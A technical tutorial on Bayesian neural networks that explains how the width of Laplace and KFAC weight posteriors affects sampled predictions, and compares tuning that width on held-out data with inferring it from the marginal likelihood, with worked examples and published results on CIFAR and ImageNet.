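Averaging probabilities in the last step gives a different result from averaging weights or logits. The average of many sampled weight matrices converges to Ŵ, so averaging weights only recovers the trained network. Averaging logits hides much of the disagreement between the sampled networks. Suppose two of them have logits of 0 and 6 for "cat" in a two-class problem, giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.998. The average probability is 0.75, but the average logit is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95.

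Averaging probabilities also gives an NLL no higher than the average NLL of the sampled networks, because −ln p is a convex function of p. If two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their NLLs average 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. However, if every sampled network is much worse than the trained one, the averaged prediction can still have a higher NLL than the trained network.

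Drawing the weights can take more computation than using them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, step 3 multiplies three matrices of that size, which takes about two billion multiplications. Running one input through the layer takes a million, so a single draw takes as much computation as running 2,000 inputs. With a diagonal posterior, one can sample each layer's outputs directly instead, but Immer and colleagues fall back on drawing whole weight matrices for KFAC. It therefore makes sense to draw the S networks once and use them for the entire test set. The sampling errors on different test inputs are then no longer independent, so the simplest way to see how much the scores depend on chance is to repeat the evaluation with a new set of draws.

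### How many samples are enough

The average of S predictions estimates the Bayesian model average with a standard error proportional to 1/√S. If the probability of "cat" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sampled networks, the average over 30 of them has a standard error of 0.2/√30 ≈ 0.037. Halving that error takes 120 networks.

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how many samples are enough. Their method, SWAG, also puts a Gaussian over the weights. After ordinary training, they continue with a high constant learning rate, use the average of the weights along the way as the mean, and estimate the covariance from the deviations. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, about three samples from this Gaussian were enough to match the NLL of the single network at the mean, and accuracy became stable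 at about 30. They used 30 samples in most of their experiments, including those with KFAC Laplace.

Thirty samples won't suit every posterior, because the error depends on how much the sampled networks disagree, and a wider posterior makes them disagree more. Using too few samples also biases the NLL upwards by roughly v/(2Sp²), where S is the number of samples and p and v are the mean and variance of the label's probability across networks. With p = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bias is about 0.06 with three samples and 0.006 with 30. Comparing several widths with only a few samples therefore tends to favour too narrow a posterior.

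### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1. During training, they use the mean and variance of the current batch. For prediction, they normally use averages stored during training, which describe the activations of the trained network. A sampled network has different weights and therefore different activations, so the stored averages no longer match them.

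A small mismatch can grow quickly with depth. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, its inputs and its outputs before normalisation both have a mean square of 1, and sampling adds noise of variance 0.001 to each weight. The noise adds about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 to the mean square of the outputs, doubling it. The stored statistics don't correct for this, so the next layer receives inputs that are too large and doubles the mean square again. After ten such layers, the mean square is about a thousand times too large. Recomputing the statistics would bring each channel back to its proper scale before the next layer.

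Maddox and colleagues found that this correction was necessary for SWAG. For two independently trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, recomputing the statistics after each draw improved the NLL significantly. On ImageNet, they used a random 10% of the training images for each sampled network, so 30 samples took the equivalent of three passes over the training set. The new statistics can be stored with the sampled weights, so they only need to be computed once for each sampled network. Computing them requires training data, which someone who has downloaded a trained network may not have.

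### What averaging does to confidence

In a two-class problem, suppose the logit varies across sampled networks like a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The average probability has no exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation:

average probability ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where the sigmoid function converts a logit to a probability. The variance has the effect of shrinking the logit towards zero. The table applies the formula to a mean logit of 3. It also gives the expected NLL on inputs of this kind, first if the network is right about 95% of them and then if it is right about 80%.

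| Standard deviation of the logit | Average probability | NLL if 95% are right | NLL if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

With a standard deviation of 10, most sampled networks assign a probability near 1 to one of the two classes, and about 38% of the sampled networks predict the opposite class from the trained network. The average probability of each class is then close to the fraction of sampled networks that predict it.

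The last two columns show that the best width depends on how often the trained network's predictions are correct. If its confidence of 0.95 is justified, any variance makes the score worse. If only 80% of such predictions are correct, a standard deviation of 3 is close to the best, and even the much too wide posterior scores better than the trained network.

Extra variance is most useful far from the training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that a classifier with ReLU activations becomes almost certain of some class when nearly any input is multiplied by a large enough number. Using a first-order expansion of the logit, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in two-class networks. As the input grows, the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to it, so their ratio levels off. If both equal 3 for some input and grow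 at the same rate from there, the averaged confidence never exceeds about 0.83, while the trained network's confidence approaches 1.

The limit depends on the posterior's width. Kristiadi and colleagues also proved that, for a Laplace approximation, confidence falls steadily as the prior variance 1/λ increases, and returns to the trained network's confidence as 1/λ goes to zero. If unfamiliar inputs were the only concern, the largest possible variance would be best, but increasing the variance also lowers confidence on the training data and similar test data, where the trained network may have been right to be confident.

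In this formula, averaging shrinks the logit but doesn't change its sign, so the more probable class stays the same and a two-class network would keep its accuracy however wide the posterior is. This assumes the sampled logits are centred on the trained network's logit, which is true to first order but can fail badly when we run the original network with sampled weights.

### Three ways to set the width

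With the exact prior, the posterior variance in a direction with curvature c is 1/(c + λ), and c is proportional to N. Three common ways to change the posterior's width are to change λ, change N, or multiply the whole covariance by a constant, and they affect different directions. The table shows their effects in a steep direction with curvature 1,000 and a nearly flat one with curvature 0.01, starting from λ = 1.

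| Change | Variance in the steep direction | Variance in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00100 | 0.99 |
| λ multiplied by 10 | 0.00099 | 0.10 |
| N multiplied by 10 | 0.00010 | 0.91 |
| Covariance multiplied by 0.1 | 0.00010 | 0.10 |

Raising λ tenfold shrinks the variance almost tenfold in the flat direction but by only 1% in the steep one. Raising N tenfold is equivalent to having seen every training example ten times, and it shrinks the variance mainly in the steep direction. Multiplying the covariance by 0.1 shrinks both variances tenfold. This is equivalent to raising λ and N tenfold together, so the three methods provide only two independent settings.

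Whether N or λ matters more depends on the input. To first order, for squared error with noise of variance 1, a direction adds c/(c + λ) to the variance of the network's output, summed over the training inputs. In the example, the steep direction adds 0.999 and the flat one 0.0099, so on inputs like the training data, nearly all the variance comes from the steep direction, and raising λ tenfold hardly reduces it. When the network's output on an unfamiliar input depends mainly on the flat direction, λ matters most and N has very little effect.

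Damping blurs this distinction because its by-product terms contain the product of N and λ. In the earlier example of a direction with eigenvalues a = 1 and g = 0, where the data provide no information, the damped precision is 225 when N = 50,000 and λ = 1. Raising N tenfold increases it to 708, and raising λ tenfold increases it to 717. With the exact prior, N would have no effect in this direction.

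All three methods are in use. *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Feng, Durner and colleagues, 2021), a study of object recognition for robots, treats both N and the prior term as settings that can be tuned on validation data. It describes the prior term as a standard deviation, but in its formula a larger value narrows the posterior, as a precision would, so it is worth checking the formula before reusing a published value.

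SWAG's formula has no λ or N, so Maddox and colleagues multiplied its covariance by a constant. Of the values they tried on CIFAR-100, 0.5 and 0.25 worked best. They had expected 0.5 because SWAG adds two covariance estimates that each include the variance of the weights.

If λ is changed after training, the trained weights are no longer the MAP estimate, because they minimise the loss for the original λ. Immer and colleagues therefore use the same λ for training and for the posterior. This keeps the derivation valid, but a λ large enough to give a suitably narrow posterior may be too strong a penalty for training.

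### Why predictions are so sensitive to the width

In a flat direction, the variance is about 1/λ. With λ = 10, sampling typically moves the weights by about 0.32 along each flat direction. The squared movements add up, so with a million flat directions, the expected squared distance from the trained weights is 1,000,000/10 = 100,000, and the distance is about 316.

This distance hardly varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The Gaussian has its highest density at the trained weights, but in so many dimensions almost none of the sampled networks are near them.

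For comparison, consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. A common initialisation gives its million weights a standard deviation of √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.045, so the weight vector has a length of about 45. If nearly all directions are flat and the weights stay about this large, the noise vector is seven times as long as the weight vector. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the weight vector's length would take a λ of about 50,000.

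The quadratic expansion is accurate only close to the trained weights, so moving far enough in a direction it treats as flat can worsen the fit to the training data. In the earlier example, the network computes w₂w₁x, both trained weights equal 1, the squared inputs sum to 24, the noise variance is 1 and λ = 1. The flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, and the posterior standard deviation along it is 1. At a distance t from the trained weights, the product of the two weights is 1 − t²/2. The product falls from 1 to 0.5 at one standard deviation and to −1 at two, where the network predicts −x instead of x. If the trained network fits the data exactly, the data term of the loss rises by 48 at two standard deviations, although the expansion predicts no change.

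The average prediction is also wrong. The product of the weights averages 0.51 over the whole Laplace posterior, so the averaged network predicts about half the correct value. With the trained weights held fixed, the average rises to 0.96 at λ = 10 and 0.998 at λ = 100. This example uses the exact GGN covariance, without Kronecker factoring, so a better approximation to the matrix would not help.

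In this example, the weights that fit the data equally well lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so a straight step along the flat direction leaves the curve. Lecture slides on Bayesian deep learning from the Technical University of Denmark describe the general case, in which a trained network's weights belong to a smoothly connected set that all make identical predictions on the training data. Moving within that set changes the network's predictions on other inputs, and a posterior should represent this uncertainty. A Gaussian follows the set only as far as the set is approximately straight.

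Immer and colleagues give a classification example small enough to compare the Laplace posterior with the true one. Their model has a slope w and a shift b, and its logit is 5 tanh(wx + b). The training set has three points labelled 0 at −6, −4 and −2, and three labelled 1 at 2, 4 and 6. The researchers drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. The samples showed that the true posterior gives practically no probability to negative slopes, which would reverse every label. The Laplace posterior is symmetric around the trained slope and extends well into the negative region. At x = 3, most of its sampled networks predict label 1 with high confidence, but a second group predicts label 0 with high confidence, so the averaged prediction is much less confident than it should be.

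In this example, the posterior based on the GGN was wider than the one based on the full Hessian. The damped posterior was the narrowest and gave the least distorted predictions, which suggests why damping makes weight sampling usable.

Depth makes the problem worse, since each layer's noise passes through the noisy layers after it. Immer and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on a two-dimensional dataset of 265 points. With one layer, sampling greatly overestimated the variance of the predictions. With two, the average prediction was nearly flat everywhere, and with three, sampling failed completely, even with a diagonal posterior.

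They argue that the problem comes from using a posterior derived from a linearised network to run the original one, and that predicting with the linearised network avoids it. Another possible explanation is that the posterior is too wide and extends beyond the region where its derivation holds. Under either explanation, weight sampling needs a posterior narrow enough for the sampled networks to behave like the trained one.

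### Too wide and too narrow

If the posterior is much too wide, the sampled networks have little in common with the trained one, and their average approaches a uniform prediction. Immer and colleagues show this with a KFAC posterior for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The trained network had 80.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.61. Sampling with the exact prior reduced accuracy to 21.7% and raised the NLL to 2.11, close to the 2.30 that results from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. With damping, sampling gave 80.8% accuracy and an NLL of 0.59.

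They chose λ for each method on validation data but still didn't find a value large enough to avoid the collapse. This is probably because they used the same λ in training, where such a large value would have damaged the network.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reliably reveal this failure. On CIFAR-10, the ECE rose only from 0.066 to 0.095, because low confidence roughly matched low accuracy. On FashionMNIST, sampling still gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the trained network, but its confidence was so low that the ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.411.

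The same posterior was better than the trained network at separating clothing from handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. When one image of each kind was chosen at random, the prediction for the digit was less certain 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the trained network. Predictions can thus rank inputs well by uncertainty even when the probabilities are far off. On CIFAR-10, however, the corresponding figure against photographs of house numbers fell from 79.2% for the trained network to 68.9% for the posterior.

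If the posterior is much too narrow, all the sampled networks agree, and averaging them gives the trained network's prediction for S times the compute. This failure is easier to miss because accuracy and NLL look normal. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) reports that a ResNet-50 sampled from a matrix normal posterior had a top-1 accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, close to the original network's. This rules out a collapse in accuracy, but a posterior with almost no variance would also have given accuracy close to the original's. Measuring how much the logits vary between sampled networks is more informative. For a logit of 3, a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the averaged probability by less than 0.001, and a standard deviation of 1 lowers it from 0.95 to 0.93.

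The range of λ between the two failures can be wide or narrow, depending on the network. If a logit depends only on flat directions, its variance is, to first order, the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the weights, divided by λ. Suppose that sum is 1,000. With λ = 100,000, the logit's standard deviation is 0.1 and averaging has no visible effect. With λ = 1,000 it is 1, and with λ = 10 it is 10, which would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.62. Doubling λ from 1,000 to 2,000 changes the averaged confidence by only about 0.01, so in this approximation the order of magnitude of λ matters much more than its exact value. A strongly nonlinear network may break down well before λ falls to 10, as in the example with two weights.

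### Why the nominal width is unreliable

In practice, N, λ and the covariance can each be wrong by a large factor, although in principle all three are fixed. N is the number of training examples, λ follows from the weight decay, and the formula gives the covariance.

Kronecker factoring is one source of error. It can make the variance of the predictions too large or too small, so no single correction to the posterior's width would suit every network.

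Incomplete training is another. After training a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 3,580 and the smallest was −272, so the loss still curved downwards in at least one direction. Using the GGN still gives a valid covariance, but it doesn't move the centre of the Gaussian to a minimum.

The posterior's width also depends on when training stops. In a two-class network, further training that raises the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the output curvature from 0.0099 to 0.0010. If the derivatives of the logit stay about the same, the curvature with respect to the weights also falls tenfold, and the posterior widens towards the prior. Two checkpoints from the same run, with the same data and λ, can therefore have posteriors of very different widths, and a network that has become overconfident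 through long training will tend to have the wider one.

Data augmentation makes N ambiguous. Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped versions of each picture. Over 300 epochs, a network trained on 50,000 pictures may see up to 15 million different versions. These are not independent observations, since 300 crops of one photograph contain far less information than 300 photographs, so N = 15 million would be much too high. But the network has fitted more than the 50,000 originals, and the likelihood used in the derivation does not account for modified copies. In steep directions, using N = 50,000 instead of 15 million makes the standard deviation 17 times larger. The curvature also depends on whether one calculates it from the original or modified pictures, because the network usually fits the originals better.

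The value of λ is perhaps the least reliable, because practitioners choose weight decay to make training work well and rarely to describe which weights are plausible. If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a penalty on their size does not favour one function over another. The penalty still affects training, because a step of a given length changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. Maddox and colleagues add that weight decay corresponds to an explicit penalty on the squared weights only for gradient descent without momentum. Most training uses momentum, which makes the implied prior vague.

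Typical weight decay coefficients also give very wide priors. Feng and colleagues trained their object classifiers with a coefficient of 0.0000035. With 50,000 training examples, that would give a λ of 0.175, and every weight that the data leave unconstrained would have a standard deviation of 2.4. That is more than 50 times the typical initial size of a weight in the layer described above. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend choosing the prior variance separately, after training, partly because someone who downloads a trained network may not know its weight decay.

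## First view: tune the scale on held-out data

If N, λ and the covariance formula can each be wrong by a large factor, a width derived from them is unlikely to be right. The simplest response is to try several widths and keep the one that gives the best predictions on labelled examples held out from training.

The argument for tuning the scale is that several errors affect the posterior's width, and nobody knows how to calculate their net effect for a particular network. Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, list three: the curvature matrix may have negative eigenvalues, the approximations that make it small enough to store may overestimate the variance in some directions, and a Gaussian may put much of its probability where the true posterior has very little. The GGN removes only the first, and damping makes the posterior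 too narrow. Some of these errors offset each other. Predictions on held-out data reflect all of them, so a search can correct their combined effect on the width without separating the causes. The search also doesn't need a realistic prior or an accurate Gaussian.

In their work on continual learning, Ritter and colleagues found direct evidence that the nominal width can be wrong. In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in sequence, and the posterior from the earlier tasks serves as the prior for the next. The network forgets old tasks if that posterior is too wide and can't learn new ones if it is too narrow. The tasks used handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different order each time. Validation error was lowest when the setting that narrows the posterior was 3 (a setting of 1 leaves the width unchanged). The Kronecker-factored posterior needed some narrowing,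 though less than the diagonal one, and Ritter and colleagues concluded that even the Kronecker-factored version probably overestimates the variance.

### The search and its cost

For a KFAC posterior with weight sampling, the search works as follows.

1. Set aside a labelled validation set, train the network on the rest, and compute the Kronecker factors once.
2. Choose a grid of widths, such as values of λ from 1 to 100,000 in tenfold steps.
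3. For each width, draw 30 or so networks, recompute their batch-normalisation statistics if they have any, and average their predicted probabilities on the validation set.
4. Calculate the NLL of the averaged predictions and keep the width with the lowest value. If that width is at the end of the grid, extend the grid.
5. Measure the final performance on test data that played no part in the choice.

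Using the same random numbers for every width makes the comparison less noisy, because the sampled networks then differ only in how far they are from the trained one.

The earlier two-class example shows what such a search would find. The trained network's logit is 3 and, to first order, its variance across sampled networks is 1,000/λ. The table gives the expected validation NLL if the network classifies 80% or 95% of such inputs correctly.

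| λ | Average probability | NLL if 80% are right | NLL if 95% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With 80% accuracy, the search picks λ = 100, which brings the average probability down to almost exactly 0.80. With 95% accuracy, the three largest values score about the same, because the trained network's confidence needs no correction. The validation examples must be new to the network because a deep network usually gets nearly all its training examples right, so a search on those would favour the narrowest posterior on the grid.

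The search takes much less computation than training but often more than building the posterior. Testing ten widths, with 30 networks per width and 5,000 validation images, takes 1.5 million forward passes, equivalent to 30 passes over a training set of 50,000 images. If a training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, the search takes around 3% as much as a 300-epoch training run. Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics on another 5,000 images for each network would double the search's computation.

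*Fast Uncertainty Estimates and Bayesian Model Averaging of DNNs*, an early workshop paper on SWAG by Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, reports that computing the variances of a diagonal Laplace posterior took about 400 seconds for VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The grid search for the posterior's scale took about another 1,000 seconds.

KFAC is slower. Kristiadi and colleagues took 78 seconds to build a KFAC posterior for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and 151 seconds to predict the test images with 20 sampled networks. Predicting them with the trained network alone took 1.2 seconds. Twenty forward passes should take only about 24 seconds, so drawing the weights probably took most of the 151 seconds. At that rate, testing ten widths would take about 25 minutes.

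### Tuned KFAC posteriors against other methods

The practice goes back to the paper that introduced the KFAC Laplace posterior. Humt and colleagues report that Ritter, Botev and Barber chose N and λ by grid search. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the criterion as the log-likelihood of validation data, and maximising this is the same as minimising NLL. Ritter and colleagues found that the Kronecker-factored posterior gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data than a diagonal Laplace posterior or dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results. It was also more robust to simple adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an input meant to make the network misclassify it.

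Maddox and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2019, when predicting with sampled weights was still the usual way to use a KFAC posterior. They tuned the posterior's scale separately for each network and dataset, using the last 5,000 CIFAR training images as a validation set, and averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks at test time. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over three runs. PreResNet-164 is a 164-layer residual network, and "SWAG mean" is the single network at the centre of the SWAG Gaussian.

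| Network | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary training (SGD) | 73.2% | 1.73 | 0.187 |
| VGG-16 | KFAC Laplace | 72.4% | 1.19 | 0.078 |
| VGG-16 | SWAG mean | 74.3% | 1.28 | 0.151 |
| VGG-16 | SWAG | 74.8% | 0.95 | 0.040 |
| PreResNet-164 | Ordinary training (SGD) | 78.5% | 0.95 | 0.101 |
| PreResNet-164 | KFAC Laplace | 78.5% | 0.79 | 0.016 |
| PreResNet-164 | SWAG mean | 80.2% | 0.74 | 0.070 |
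| PreResNet-164 | SWAG | 79.9% | 0.66 | 0.059 |

Compared with ordinary training, the tuned KFAC posterior cut VGG-16's NLL by almost a third and its ECE by more than half, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. For PreResNet-164, it reduced the ECE to about a sixth of its original value and left accuracy unchanged. Maddox and colleagues also tested a wide residual network and ran all three architectures on CIFAR-10. KFAC Laplace had a lower NLL and ECE than ordinary training in all six cases. The smallest gain on CIFAR-100 was for the wide residual network, whose NLL fell from 0.80 to 0.77. With ordinary training, that network was already the least overconfident of the three, with an ECE of 0.048.

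SWAG had a lower NLL than KFAC Laplace in all six cases, but this doesn't necessarily mean its covariance is better. SWAG also centres its Gaussian on the averaged weights, whereas the KFAC Gaussians were probably centred on the ordinary networks, since their accuracies are close to those of ordinary training. For PreResNet-164, the SWAG mean alone had a lower NLL than the tuned KFAC posterior. Measured from their own starting points, KFAC reduced the NLL by 0.54 for VGG-16 and 0.16 for PreResNet-164, and SWAG by 0.33 and 0.08. But KFAC started with more overconfidence to remove, so its larger reductions don't show that its covariance is better. A fair test would put both covariances around the same weights.

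The accuracy loss for VGG-16 shows that the best width is a compromise. Noise large enough to correct the network's overconfidence also pushed some sampled networks into worse solutions, but the search chose that width because the NLL still fell overall. Maddox and colleagues don't say which score they used to tune the KFAC scale, and tuning for accuracy would probably have given a narrower posterior.

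### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data contains no unfamiliar inputs, so it is little help in choosing how wide the posterior should be for them. λ acts mainly on the flat directions, so several values can give almost the same validation NLL but very different confidence on outliers. For this reason, Kristiadi and colleagues call validation likelihood inadequate for their purpose.

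*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) reports the same problem with a related setting, the variance of the Gaussian noise that its method adds to the sampled networks' outputs. Tuning this variance on validation likelihood alone tended to leave the network overconfident away from the training data.

The remedy in both papers is to add a term for outliers to the objective. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the prior variance that minimises

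validation NLL − α · (average entropy of the predictions on outliers)

where α sets the weight of the second term. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With ten classes, it is 0 for a prediction that gives all its probability to one class and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for a uniform one. They set α to 0.25 and used images of uniform random noise as the outliers, so they needed no extra data collection.

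With these settings, the outliers have considerable influence. Moving from complete certainty to a uniform prediction on the noise images improves the objective by 0.25 × 2.30 ≈ 0.58, enough to offset an increase of up to 0.58 in validation NLL. The table shows how a KFAC posterior tuned this way performed for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Confidence is the average probability of the top class. The separation score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a more confident prediction than a random outlier.

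| Test images | Confidence, trained network | Confidence, KFAC | Separation, trained network | Separation, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 86.5% | – | – |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 43.0% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of scenes | 74.5% | 47.6% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7% | 61.8% | 10.9% | 87.6% |

The improvement is large in the last row, where the trained network was more confident about extreme noise than about real photographs. On the two sets of natural images, KFAC lowered confidence substantially but barely changed the separation, because it also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, which should bring average confidence close to accuracy, the same network had a mean confidence of 95.4% on CIFAR-10. The KFAC posterior was therefore probably underconfident on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points.

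Adding outliers to the objective only partly answers the objection. The outliers favor a wider posterior, but one width still has to serve both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and α determines which takes priority. The right α depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, so no validation score can determine it. Random noise is also easy to distinguish from the training data, so a posterior tuned on it may be too narrow for unfamiliar images that resemble that data more closely.

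### Searching over several scales

A single multiplier can make the posterior wider or narrower but can't change its shape. In a workshop paper, Maddox and colleagues trained a small network on noisy points from the curve y = x³ and tuned the scale of a diagonal Laplace posterior on validation data. Even at the best scale, the predictions were uncertain everywhere, including where training data was plentiful. A useful posterior for this problem would have been narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, and no multiple of the diagonal covariance had that property.

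Giving different layers their own N and λ adds flexibility, which is useful because the size of the curvature varies greatly between layers. But each added pair makes the grid search much larger. With ten values for each setting, a grid has 100 points for one pair of N and λ, and 10,000 for two pairs.

Humt and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of trials. After each trial, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, to the scores so far. It predicts the score at every untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next trial uses a setting whose predicted score is good, or uncertain enough to be worth checking. Standard rules for choosing the next setting balance these two criteria differently, so at each step the method picks one of three rules at random, favouring those whose earlier suggestions scored well.

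They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, using a diagonal Laplace posterior and 30 samples per trial. The objective to minimise was the classification error plus the ECE, both in percentage points. On average over 20 runs, Bayesian optimisation needed seven trials to beat the original network, while random search needed 13. The next table shows the results after 50 trials, with the objective calculated from the reported accuracy and ECE.

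| Settings | Search | Accuracy | ECE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 93.32% | 4.57 | 11.25 |
| One pair of N and λ | Random | 93.68% | 0.41 | 6.73 |
| One pair of N and λ | Bayesian optimisation | 93.60% | 0.18 | 6.58 |
| Two pairs | Random | 93.80% | 0.70 | 6.90 |
| Two pairs | Bayesian optimisation | 93.62% | 0.17 | 6.55 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from tuning one pair of settings. Giving the final layer its own pair lowered the cost by only 0.03 with Bayesian optimisation, and it raised the cost with random search because 50 random trials cover four settings less thoroughly than two. This is weak support for separate scales, at least with a diagonal posterior and this measure of cost.

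The very low ECEs may also be lower than they would be on new images. The original network's scores in the results match its scores on the 5,000 images used for tuning, so Humt and colleagues seem to have measured the final performance on those images too. With 5,000 images, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically have an ECE of a few tenths of a percentage point by chance.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by tuning on one half of the official validation set and testing on the other. The network, DenseNet-121, started with an accuracy of 74.42% and an ECE of 2.63. Both searches found settings that improved on the original network with only ten trials, and Bayesian optimisation reached a lower ECE and a slightly higher accuracy than random search.

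### The need for spare data

Maddox and colleagues held out 5,000 images for validation, a tenth of the CIFAR training set, and a network trained without them may be slightly worse. One could retrain on all the data after choosing the width, but the new network will have different curvature, so the old width may no longer suit it. Someone tuning the width for a downloaded network needs labelled examples that were not in its training set, but may not know which examples those are.

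A search over a single number needs few examples, however. In the two-class example with 80% accuracy, λ = 100 has an NLL 0.084 lower than λ = 1,000. Both values are tested on the same images, so only the variation in the difference between their losses matters. With 500 validation images, the standard error of that difference is about 0.021, so the search would almost always pick the better value. Kristiadi and colleagues used 2,000 validation images for their ten-class and hundred-class problems. Tuning more settings requires more examples. The need for validation data is a serious obstacle where labels are scarce, as in much of medicine, or where the data arrive as a stream of new tasks.

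### The choice of score

Different scores can favour different posteriors. In the PreResNet-164 results above, KFAC Laplace had a lower ECE than SWAG, 0.016 against 0.059, but a higher NLL, 0.79 against 0.66. Across the six CIFAR comparisons by Maddox and colleagues, KFAC Laplace had the lower ECE in three and never had the lower NLL. A researcher who looked only at ECE could reasonably call the two methods equal, but would always prefer SWAG if choosing by NLL.

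Humt and colleagues chose error plus ECE because a network can overfit so that its NLL gets worse while its accuracy improves. That is a reason not to judge a classifier by NLL alone, but a weak argument against using NLL to set the posterior's width. A rising NLL with improving accuracy usually means growing overconfidence, which a wider posterior should correct.

Their own cost also has a flaw, since uninformative confidence can have an ECE of zero. A classifier with 93.6% accuracy that assigned a confidence of 0.936 to every prediction would have a total cost of 6.40, lower than any in the table. If it divided the remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes, its NLL would be 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the tuned KFAC posterior for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which had slightly lower accuracy.

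NLL doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities. This makes it the better default for choosing the width, with accuracy and ECE as checks. But we can't conclude from a good NLL on familiar data that the curvature helped, since temperature scaling also corrects confidence with one number chosen on held-out data.

### Software support

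Daxberger and colleagues built both the posterior and the search into laplace, a library for PyTorch. After the user fits a KFAC or other Laplace posterior to a trained network, one function call selects the prior precision using a validation set. Their example calls this option "CV", for cross-validation, although it uses a single held-out set. The user can then predict with sampled weights or with a linearised network. These two methods can need very different values of λ, so it is safest to tune with the same prediction method as the final system.

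By default, however, the library applies KFAC to the last layer only and sets the prior precision by maximising the marginal likelihood. This method requires no validation data, and Daxberger and colleagues consider it more principled than validation search.

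## Second view: infer the scale from the training data

The prior precision λ is part of the probabilistic model, like the weights, so the training data contain information about it too. A prior with λ = 1 implies weights of magnitude around 1, while λ = 10,000 implies weights of around 0.01, and one of these priors will usually make the observed labels more probable than the other. On the second view, we should therefore use Bayes' rule to infer λ as well as the weights, without holding out any labelled data for validation.

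MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* lists four practical advantages. All the labelled data can go into training. One can adjust λ during training instead of retraining the network for each value. The score isn't noisy, whereas a validation score depends on which examples are in the validation set. Finally, the score has a gradient with respect to every setting, so one can optimise many settings at once, which is impractical with a grid search.

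### The Laplace marginal likelihood

The score is the marginal likelihood, p(D | λ), which appeared earlier as the denominator in Bayes' rule. It is the probability of the training labels averaged over all possible weights, each weighted by its prior density. It doesn't depend on any particular w, but it does depend on λ, because λ sets the prior. For a network with d weights, the Laplace approximation to it is

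log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log det(C + λI)

The first term measures how well the trained network fits the data. The second is a penalty on large weights, and it grows with λ because a narrow prior makes large weights implausible. The last two terms compare the volume of the posterior with the volume of the prior. If s₁, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of C, these two terms add up to

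½ ∑ᵢ log(λ / (sᵢ + λ))

In direction i, the prior has standard deviation 1/√λ and the posterior has 1/√(sᵢ + λ), so each term in the sum is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the prior one. The term is zero if the data provide no information about that direction and negative otherwise.

The earlier model with one weight and 24 measurements shows why a posterior much narrower than the prior lowers the score. With λ = 1, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior 0.2, so the logarithm of the posterior-to-prior ratio is −1.6. With λ = 0.01, the prior's standard deviation is 10, the posterior's is still about 0.2, and the logarithm falls to −3.9. The wider prior spreads its probability over a range ten times as large, and the data rule out nearly all of that range. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* suggests thinking of a model as a number of equivalent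 submodels, only one of which remains after the data arrive. Here there are about five submodels with the narrow prior and 49 with the wide one.

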